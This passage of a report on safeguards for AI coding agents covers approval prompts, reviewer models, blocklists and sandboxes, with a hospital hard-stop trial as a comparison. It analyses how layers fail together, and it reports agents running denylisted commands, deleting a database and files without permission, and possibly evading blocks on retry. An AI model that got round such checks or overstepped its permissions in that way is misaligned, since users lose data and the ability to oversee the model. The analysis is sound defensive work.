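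In a second group in Yan's study, a model automatically approved eight of the 18 actions and left the other ten for participants to review, including all seven that went beyond the task. These participants blocked only 53.9% of the seven, no better than the people who saw all 18 prompts. Ten prompts in about two minutes is still a lot, so the result doesn't rule out that people would be more careful if prompts were rare.

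A third group wrote a standing rule for each of four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of what they were asked about. When prompted under the "ask" rules, they stopped 66 of 199 overreaching actions, while the "never" rules stopped all 31 they covered. Overall, the group blocked about 40% of overreaching actions, a smaller share than people without rules. Some members joined after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison between groups. Still, an "ask" rule only postpones the decision to a moment when the person may be less inclined to refuse.

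Better explanations seem to help people reject unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues compared four prompts, each with 20 people. With a short description of the action, participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the call cut this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log of events cut it to 32.5%. The fourth prompt arranged the same facts to show what the action would lead to, for example that a file the agent was about to send contained data the user had said to keep back. This cut approvals to 24.2%, although the improvement over the plain log could be due to chance.

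Participants took longer to review the better prompts, with a median of 33 seconds per decision for the full explanation and 16 seconds for the short description. They also refused harmless requests slightly more often with the full explanation. At 33 seconds each, fifty prompts would take nearly half an hour, so few developers would put up with them for routine commands.

None of these experiments tested a rare prompt with a good explanation. Claude Code's deletion prompt in bypass mode comes close, since it names the flagged command and the agent seldom asks for anything else. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect support for such prompts. Its 303 participants worked with agents that an attacker had secretly compromised, and only 8.6% noticed. The results favour warnings that interrupt the person's work and take little effort to check. A deletion prompt that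 stops the session and shows the folder at risk does both, but nobody has published how often people approve one by mistake.

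## A hospital trial of a stop that doctors could barely override

Doctors were dismissing computer warnings long before developers began clicking through approval prompts, and medical researchers have tested one remedy, a warning that is hard to dismiss. In a trial at two Philadelphia hospitals, such a warning changed what doctors prescribed, but an ethics board ended the trial early because four patients had gone without drugs they needed.

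### Soft stops and hard stops

Doctors in many hospitals order drugs through a program that checks each order for problems, such as an allergy, an unsafe dose or a clash with another drug. If the program finds a problem, its response depends on how the hospital has set up the alert.

| Kind of alert | What happens to the order | Closest counterpart in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Passive alert | It goes through, and information appears on the screen | A warning in the status bar |
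| Soft stop | It waits until the doctor acknowledges the alert or gives a reason | An approval prompt |
| Nearly hard stop | The program blocks it unless the doctor uses a deliberately inconvenient procedure | A block that an administrator can lift |
| Hard stop | The program blocks it | A fixed blocklist |

Medical sources don't all define a hard stop the same way. Penn Medicine, the health system that ran the trial, distinguishes a hard stop from a nearly hard one, as in the table. A review by Yale University researchers, summarised in TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, also counts a block as a hard stop if a third party can override it. A block that a pharmacist can lift over the phone is not a hard stop under the stricter definition used for agents.

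### How often doctors override ordinary alerts

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Their most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. In studies where pharmacists or doctors later checked the overrides against guidelines, they judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate.

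How often an override is appropriate depends on the kind of alert. In a study by Nanji and colleagues that the review includes, doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 60% of drug interaction alerts. The checkers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the interaction overrides. A high override rate therefore doesn't show that doctors are being careless, just as a high approval rate for an agent's prompts doesn't show that its users are.

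Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only one of 22 earlier reviews had defined alert fatigue measurably, and that review only counted alerts. They propose measuring it as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. The drop in refusals among Anthropic's testers as prompts accumulated is closer to this measure than any overall approval rate.

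Making alerts better informed may help more than making them more intrusive. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes a comparison of two commercial alert programs run on the same patients. The program that tailored its alerts to the patient's record produced 93% fewer alerts and was better at identifying real problems.

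### The warfarin trial

Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic often sold as Bactrim, makes bleeding much more likely in people who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Pharmacists at the Philadelphia hospitals already phoned doctors who ordered the two together. Even so, 166 inpatients received both in the year to mid-2004, according to *Optimizing Use of Drugs*, a set of slides from CCEB, the university's biostatistics centre. Some patients need both drugs. For example, people with HIV may need the antibiotic to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia.

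*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial, which their team published in the *Archives of Internal Medicine* in 2010. Starting in August 2006, the team randomly assigned 985 clinicians to a new alert and 986 to the existing practice of phone calls from pharmacists. All the clinicians were resident physicians except for 99 nurse practitioners.

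In the alert group, the program blocked an order for either drug if the patient was already on the other, or if both were ordered at once. A pop-up described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Clinicians could override the block by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. They used the second option for only seven alerts.

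The pop-up had instructions for doctors ordering the antibiotic to contact the pharmacy if the need was urgent. For warfarin orders, the instructions were to stop the antibiotic first, and the text included no exception for patients who needed both drugs.

The table combines results from Strom and Schinnar with more detailed counts from HealthExec's *AIM Feature*. For the comparison group, the researchers counted orders that would have triggered the alert.

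| | New alert | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Orders for either drug | 4,203 | 4,623 |
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Drug reordered within 10 minutes | 83 (42.8%) | 128 (86.5%) |
| Drug not reordered within 10 minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

The alert roughly halved the share of cases in which the clinician reordered the drug. Strom and Schinnar write that clinicians with the alert were 88% less likely to reorder, after adjusting for differences between clinicians. The 88% is a reduction in odds, which looks larger than the reduction in probability when reordering is this common.

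The ten-minute measure is also rough. If a pharmacist phoned half an hour later and the doctor changed the prescription, the trial presumably didn't count this as a success, so it may understate how well the phone calls worked. A doctor who followed the pop-up by stopping the antibiotic and then ordered warfarin again might have counted as a failure. The trial didn't establish how many patients went on to bleed.

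The alert worked best in the first three months. Its effect then declined steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end. The 55 clinicians who triggered the alert did so three or four times each on average, which seems too few for them to have stopped noticing it. They may have learned how to get past it, or its novelty may have worn off.

### Four patients who did not get their drugs on time

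The ethics board was at first so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether it was ethical to withhold it from the comparison group. It approved the trial on the condition that someone monitor the results every month. According to the slides, a monitoring board reviewed every alert the program triggered.

The trial ended on 13 February 2007, a few weeks early. One patient had received the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient had not been prescribed it preventively. Two others had received warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three. The researchers checked the four patients' records and found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The ethics board still considered the delays serious enough to stop the trial. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), the hospitals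 abandoned the alert and went on using the pharmacists' calls.

The alert group's 194 alerts involved 52 patients. If all four patients with a delayed or missed treatment were among them, that is about 8% of the patients affected by a block. With numbers this small, the true rate could be from about 2% to 19%. Strom and Schinnar give no matching count for the comparison group, where a pharmacist's call could also have delayed a drug. They accept that the trial doesn't settle whether the harm outweighed the benefit. The board could see the four cases in individual records, but it could not see any bleeds the alert may have prevented.

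A call to the pharmacy should take minutes, but two of the patients waited three days, so a slow exception route probably doesn't explain the delays by itself. It seems more likely that someone gave up on the order after the block, or thought a colleague was dealing with it, and nobody went back to it. The researchers had set out to look for harms including a patient's long-term warfarin being stopped by accident.

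### Later evidence on hard stops

The Yale review covered 32 articles, and most found that hard stops improved the care they were aimed at. Hospitals reported, for example, fewer blood clots in trauma patients and fewer unnecessary scans for back pain. Of the four studies that compared hard stops directly with soft ones, three found that hard stops worked better and one found little difference. None of the 32 articles compared how often the two kinds of alert led to patient harm.

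Some clinicians worked around the blocks. When one hospital required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy before completing a note, the doctors avoided the note template, and the hospital got no more of this information than before. In another study, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false data to stay below the threshold that triggered a block. In a third, many clinicians clicked through a compulsory pain assessment by the fastest route, even when this produced a contradictory record. Clinicians accepted hard stops more readily where hospitals involved users and responded quickly to complaints. One study attributed the acceptance of hard stops to how rarely they appeared.

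Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed studies of prescribing alerts of every strength. Alerts improved prescribing in 58 of 69 studies, but in a smaller share of the randomised trials (8 of 13) than of the other studies (50 of 56). Only 11 studies reported what happened to patients. Seven of these found a benefit, and one found a rise in infections after surgery, which its authors considered within acceptable limits. Most of the 69 studies did not meet the review's quality criteria.

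AHRQ's review, which covers research up to April 2023, reaches a similar conclusion. The reviewers have moderate confidence that alerts reduce medication errors and low confidence that they reduce injuries from drugs. The estimates of benefits and harms come from different studies, so the reviewers can't say how much good the alerts do on balance. The warfarin trial is unusual because its researchers looked for both benefits and harms in the same hospitals at the same time.

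ISMP, a US organisation for medication safety, still recommends a hard stop for methotrexate tablets in its 2024–2025 guidance for hospitals. Patients with conditions such as arthritis take this drug once a week, and taking it daily by mistake can kill them. Some cancer treatments do require daily doses, so the program should block a daily order until someone verifies a suitable cancer diagnosis. This stop is easier to justify than the warfarin alert because the legitimate exception depends only on the diagnosis, which the doctor ordering the drug will usually know.

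### What a wrong block costs an agent's user

Studies of agents count wrong blocks but rarely track what happens next. A false positive rate gives the same weight to a blocked test run, which delays work by a few seconds, and a blocked repair to a website that is losing orders. OpenAI went a little further and reported what its agent did after seven denials, but it didn't report how long users took to answer when the agent asked them, or whether the wait did any damage.

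Companies that run reviewer models could find this out by copying the Philadelphia researchers. They already log denied actions, at least for some users. They could sample the harmless denials and follow each task to its end, recording whether the agent finished it, how long the block delayed it and whether anyone noticed a missing step.

A hard stop on an agent will usually do much less harm than one in a hospital. An agent learns of the denial immediately and can try another approach within seconds, whereas a busy doctor may have moved on to the next patient. The developer can also run the command outside the agent. If an agent can't delete `old-site` tonight, the folder usually just takes up disk space until morning. A delayed shell command rarely endangers anyone, so although four treatment delays justified ending the hospital trial, four delayed commands would not justify removing a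 rule that protects someone's home folder.

The agent's speed has a drawback, though. Its second attempt may be a safer route to the same goal, or it may evade the block, as hospital staff seem to have done by entering false data. A doctor who evades a block at least knows the patient and is answerable for the decision.

Delay matters more when an agent looks after a running system. Suppose an attacker is copying customer records from a server at 2 am, and the agent watching it tries to shut the machine down. Hermes Agent's blocklist would block the command, and the person on call may be asleep or have only a phone. Operators of such agents need to set up and test a way to reach someone who can act from outside the agent before the first emergency.

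The three-day delays also suggest a simpler precaution for ordinary tasks. If the nightly clean-up skips a deletion and its summary lists only the logs it compressed, the developer may not find out until the disk is full. The program could put every blocked action at the top of the summary and keep each one there until somebody runs it or decides against it.

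## What remains when one layer is off and another misses

The Philadelphia alert did harm by blocking drugs that patients needed. An agent's safeguards can also fail by letting a dangerous command through. The damage then depends on which other safeguards are on and whether they make the same mistake.

### Four dangerous actions in eleven configurations

The table shows what happens when an agent attempts four actions: deleting everything from the root of the file system, deleting a folder of photographs outside the project (`~/client-photos`), deleting a database at a hosting company by web request, as happened at PocketOS, and uploading a file of passwords to an unfamiliar site. In every case, somebody is at the terminal, the command has its usual form, and the user has written no allow, ask or deny rules. "Reviewer" means that a reviewer model decides. The Codex rows are as of June 2026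 and the others as of November.

| Configuration | Whole disk | `~/client-photos` | Cloud database | Password file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent, smart mode | Blocked | Reviewer | Probably runs | Reviewer |
| Hermes Agent, approvals off | Blocked | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Hermes Agent, in a container | Runs inside the container (unclear) | Out of reach unless the container shares the folder | Runs if the container holds the token | Runs if the container holds the file |
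| Claude Code, Manual mode | Prompt | Prompt | Prompt | Prompt |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Prompt, then denial after two minutes | Reviewer | Reviewer | Reviewer |
| Claude Code, bypass mode | Prompt, then denial after two minutes | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Claude Code, bypass mode with the deletion prompt off | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Codex, sandbox with prompts | Working folder lost, prompt for the rest (unclear) | Prompt | Prompt | Prompt |
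| Codex, sandbox with Auto-review | Working folder lost, reviewer for the rest (unclear) | Reviewer | Reviewer | Reviewer |
| Codex, sandbox, never asks | Working folder lost, the rest safe (unclear) | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Codex, full access | Runs | Runs | Runs (unclear for a connected app) | Runs |

In Hermes Agent's July code, the blocklist was off in containers, and Nous Research's November documentation doesn't make clear whether it is still off. OpenAI does not describe what happens when a command to delete everything on the disk starts inside the sandbox. Commands can write in the working folder, so it would probably delete the files there, apart from the read-only `.git` folder. OpenAI requires approval for any call that a connected app marks as destructive, yet describes full access as having no approvals, so a database deletion through such an app might still prompt for approval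 under full access.

With approvals off, Hermes Agent still blocks a command to delete the whole disk and Claude Code still prompts before running it, but the other three actions run in both. Turning approvals off in Hermes Agent changes little for the database, because the web request probably runs in smart mode too.

In bypass mode, Claude Code would prompt the user about the photographs if their folder were directly under the root, at `/client-photos`, because Anthropic treats every folder there as a critical path. Most people keep their files inside the home folder, where the prompt doesn't apply.

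The entries in the last two columns for Codex's sandbox hold only while the network is off. If the developer turns it on so that `npm install` works, the database deletion and the upload can both run inside the sandbox, where neither the user nor the reviewer checks them. OpenAI offers a separate network policy that limits which sites commands can reach, but that policy is off by default.

### A missed deletion becomes an ordinary command

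Anthropic warns that if its check misses a deletion of a critical path, the deletion "gets no special handling". Whatever approves shell commands in that session can then approve it.

The same miss therefore has different consequences in each mode. In Manual mode, the developer sees an ordinary prompt; in auto mode, the reviewer decides whether to allow the deletion; and in bypass mode, the deletion runs. Claude Code's sandbox also has an auto-allow setting, which runs sandboxed commands without a prompt. A missed deletion would also run under this setting, but the operating system would confine it to the folders the sandbox can write to.

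An allow rule can remove the remaining layer even in the stricter modes. If a settings file allows any `rm` command, as UpGuard found many do, a deletion that the deletion check misses can run without a prompt in Manual mode. The same could happen in auto mode, because Anthropic's list of broad rules that auto mode suspends does not include rules for `rm`. The developer may have written the rule for build folders and assumed the check would catch more harmful deletions.

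Hermes Agent has a similar dependency. If its blocklist misses a command while approvals are on, the longer list of commands that trigger an approval prompt may still catch it. With approvals off, only the user's deny rules, if any, remain.

### The expected loss with one layer and with two

Suppose that agents issue 1,000 dangerous commands. Fifty are catastrophic, such as deleting a home folder, and each does 1,000 units of damage if it runs. The other 950 are ordinary, such as deleting a build folder that somebody still needed, and each does one unit of damage. A hard stop blocks 90% of the catastrophic commands and none of the ordinary ones. A reviewer model blocks 89% of the commands that reach it, the rate auto mode achieved in Anthropic's experiment. All the other figures in this example are invented.

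| Safeguards | Catastrophic commands that run | Ordinary commands that run | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 950 | 50,950 |
| Hard stop only | 5 | 950 | 5,950 |
| Reviewer only | 5.5 | 104.5 | About 5,605 |
| Both, if their misses are unrelated | 0.55 | 104.5 | About 655 |
| Both, if the reviewer misses everything the hard stop misses | 5 | 104.5 | About 5,105 |

With approvals off, no reviewer checks the commands, so the five catastrophic ones that the hard stop fails to recognise all run (second row). They account for 5,000 of the 5,950 units.

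The last two rows differ by a factor of almost eight, although each safeguard has the same error rate in both. The hard stop misses five of the 50 catastrophic commands, and the reviewer, tested alone, misses an average of 5.5. In the last row, the reviewer also misses all five commands that the hard stop misses. A company that tested each safeguard separately could not tell which row described its product. It would have to test both safeguards on the same commands and count how many got past both. Anthropic did this for a person and a reviewer model when it compared testers with auto mode, and their misses overlapped more than chance would explain.

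A catastrophic command that gets past both safeguards does more harm than all 950 ordinary ones together, so the commands that both miss matter most in this example. The reviewer alone does slightly better than the hard stop alone, but the hard stop would do better if each catastrophe did more than about 1,700 units of harm. The example leaves out the drawbacks of blocking harmless commands and assumes that the agent doesn't try again after a block.

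In autumn 2026, Anthropic changed how its deletion check and its reviewer work together. In September, *Choose a permission mode* described the check as a "circuit breaker" against model error. In auto mode, however, Claude Code sent the deletions it recognised to the reviewer. The check only prevented an allow rule from skipping the review, so the reviewer alone decided on those deletions. By November, a recognised deletion led to a prompt or a denial by default, and the reviewer handled only the deletions that the check had missed.

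Users can return to the older arrangement, perhaps without meaning to, by setting the launch variable `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_DANGEROUS_RM_TIMEOUT`. In bypass mode, it removes the countdown from the prompt, as its name suggests, but in auto mode it returns the decision to the reviewer.

### Layers that share a weakness

Engineers use the term *common-cause failure* for a single fault that disables several safeguards at once. Two smoke alarms on the same fuse both stop working when it blows.

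According to Nous Research, the user's deny rules and the detector for dangerous commands in Hermes Agent use the same normalised form of a command. Normalising rewrites a command in a standard form so that, for example, a difference in quotation marks does not prevent a match. Sharing this step means that a correction to it improves both layers, but also that both can miss a command the program normalises wrongly.

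In smart mode, the reviewer and the user can't make up for this, because a command that the prompt list misses never reaches either of them. If a developer has a deny rule against forced pushes, one parsing error could defeat all four apparent layers of protection: the rule, the prompt list, the reviewer and the developer's own judgement.

The overlap is partial because Hermes Agent also compares deny rules with the program names it extracts from a command. A deny rule can therefore match a command that the prompt list does not.

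Failing closed on commands that the program can't parse doesn't help here, because the program has read the command wrongly without detecting a problem.

Two layers can also fail together if they depend on the same settings file. Hermes Agent keeps its approval mode and the user's deny rules in one configuration file, and changes to either take effect immediately, so one bad edit could turn off the prompts and delete the rules. The hardline blocklist would still apply because it is part of the program's code. This is a good reason to have a hard stop even if it covers few commands.

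OpenAI uses a separate agent as the reviewer because the main agent, under pressure to finish its task, may treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. The reviewer isn't trying to finish that task, but two models from one company may still make the same mistake, such as assuming that a volume belongs to a test environment.

The code editor Cursor uses a reviewer that may come from a different company than the agent's model. Cursor's *Run Modes* lists Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the reviewer's model, with Anthropic's Haiku as a fallback. A model from another company may make different mistakes, which would move the result towards the 655 in the example. But these models are small and may also make more mistakes. The reviewer can read a script before allowing the agent to run it, which should catch some cases where the command itself looks harmless.

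### Cursor's denylist

In 2025, Cursor let users run commands automatically except for those on a denylist. Some users reported that the list did not hold.

In July 2025, *Agent Bypasses Denylist*, a post by tumeden on Cursor's forum, reported that the agent in version 1.2.1 had started a server with `npm`, even though that command was on the denylist. The user had added it because the agent kept starting the server unasked. Someone who replied forwarded the report to the company. In an undated thread on the same forum, datproto described the agent installing packages without confirmation, even though the install command was on the denylist. Another user there had the same problem with a different command.

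A third participant in that thread fixed the problem by deleting an auto-run prompt, an extra instruction about what to run automatically. One setting may have overridden another, in which case a better list of patterns would not have helped. Nobody in either thread confirmed a cause.

Cursor responded by removing the denylist. When a user of version 1.3.0 complained that the agent had deleted a file without permission, someone replied that the "denylist is being deprecated" (positron, *Executes commands without permission*). In its changelog for version 1.3, Cursor presents replacing the denylist with allowlists as a security improvement.

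The change follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, since a command that is not on the allowlist triggers a prompt instead of running. An allowlist can still let through something its author did not intend to allow. In October 2025, Cursor's *Agent Security* stated that the company did not consider its allowlist a security control. By September 2026, Cursor described all its run modes as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary".

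A report from summer 2026 shows how a user can lose a layer without noticing. In *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a developer who always used the allowlist found that the agent was running commands without approval, including one that deleted a database. The mode had changed to Auto-review, in which Cursor runs commands in a sandbox where possible and sends most others to its reviewer. The developer switched it back to the allowlist at least ten times.

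According to the reply, the prompt for approving a command included an "Enable Auto-review" box that was ticked by default. Clicking "Run" without unticking it approved the command and also turned on Auto-review for later ones, so the developer no longer reviewed them. Auto-review then failed to prevent the deletion. It is unclear from the thread whether the automated reviewer approved the deletion command or the sandbox allowed it.

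Cursor defended the suggestion by saying that Auto-review is safer for most people who use an allowlist and click "Run" without thinking. Anthropic's experiment gives this some support. But Cursor should have asked about the mode separately, because people who click without reading are the least likely to notice a ticked box that changes a safety setting.

### Limits that do not depend on reading the command

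A sandbox can stop a command that blocklists, reviewers and people have all wrongly allowed because, unlike them, it doesn't depend on predicting what the command will do before it runs.

In the worst case with both safeguards, five catastrophic commands run. If a sandbox stopped four of them, the expected loss would fall from about 5,105 to about 1,105. The figure of four is invented too, but a sandbox can reduce the loss without being better than the other layers, as long as it fails for different reasons. The ordinary losses would hardly change, because most of them happen in folders where the agent is supposed to work.

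The fifth command might be a database deletion, which a sandbox would allow if it went over a connection the agent needs. Narrow credentials can still prevent it. In Snowflake's products, the database checks the user's role on every query, and Snowflake says it still does so in its agent's auto mode. If the role can only read a table, the agent cannot delete it, even if every check on the command has failed.

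Secrets can be protected by keeping them away from the agent. According to OpenAI, the cloud version of Codex makes stored secrets available while a set-up script installs what the project needs, then removes them before the agent starts. The agent therefore cannot upload a stored password, but it also cannot use one to test the application against a live service, so some tasks will need a different arrangement.

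Such limits can loosen over time. Hermes Agent's Docker containers start without the host's environment variables, where developers often store access tokens. But when the agent loads a skill that declares it needs a token, Hermes Agent automatically passes that token into the container if the user has set it, according to Nous Research. A container that held no useful credentials at first may therefore hold several months later.

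A sandbox is also less independent if another layer can let commands out of it. In Codex, a mistaken approval from the reviewer lets a command run outside the sandbox. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent names the sites that a sandboxed command needs, and the reviewer approves them together with the command. If the reviewer approves a site by mistake, the sandbox opens the connection.

Claude Code's bypass mode weakens the sandbox more directly. By default, the agent can retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and Anthropic says that bypass mode or an allow rule can approve the retry without a prompt. A developer who turns on both the sandbox and bypass mode may not realize that commands are confined to the sandbox only in strict sandbox mode, which turns retries off. Codex's policy of never asking for approval also prevents retries outside the sandbox.

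These exits exist because a closed sandbox is inconvenient. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. A developer who wants to skip approvals could do the configuration once for each project, by turning on strict mode and allowing only the sites the project uses. The agent then couldn't reach the photographs outside the project. If one of the permitted sites is the hosting company, the agent could still delete the database if its token allows it.
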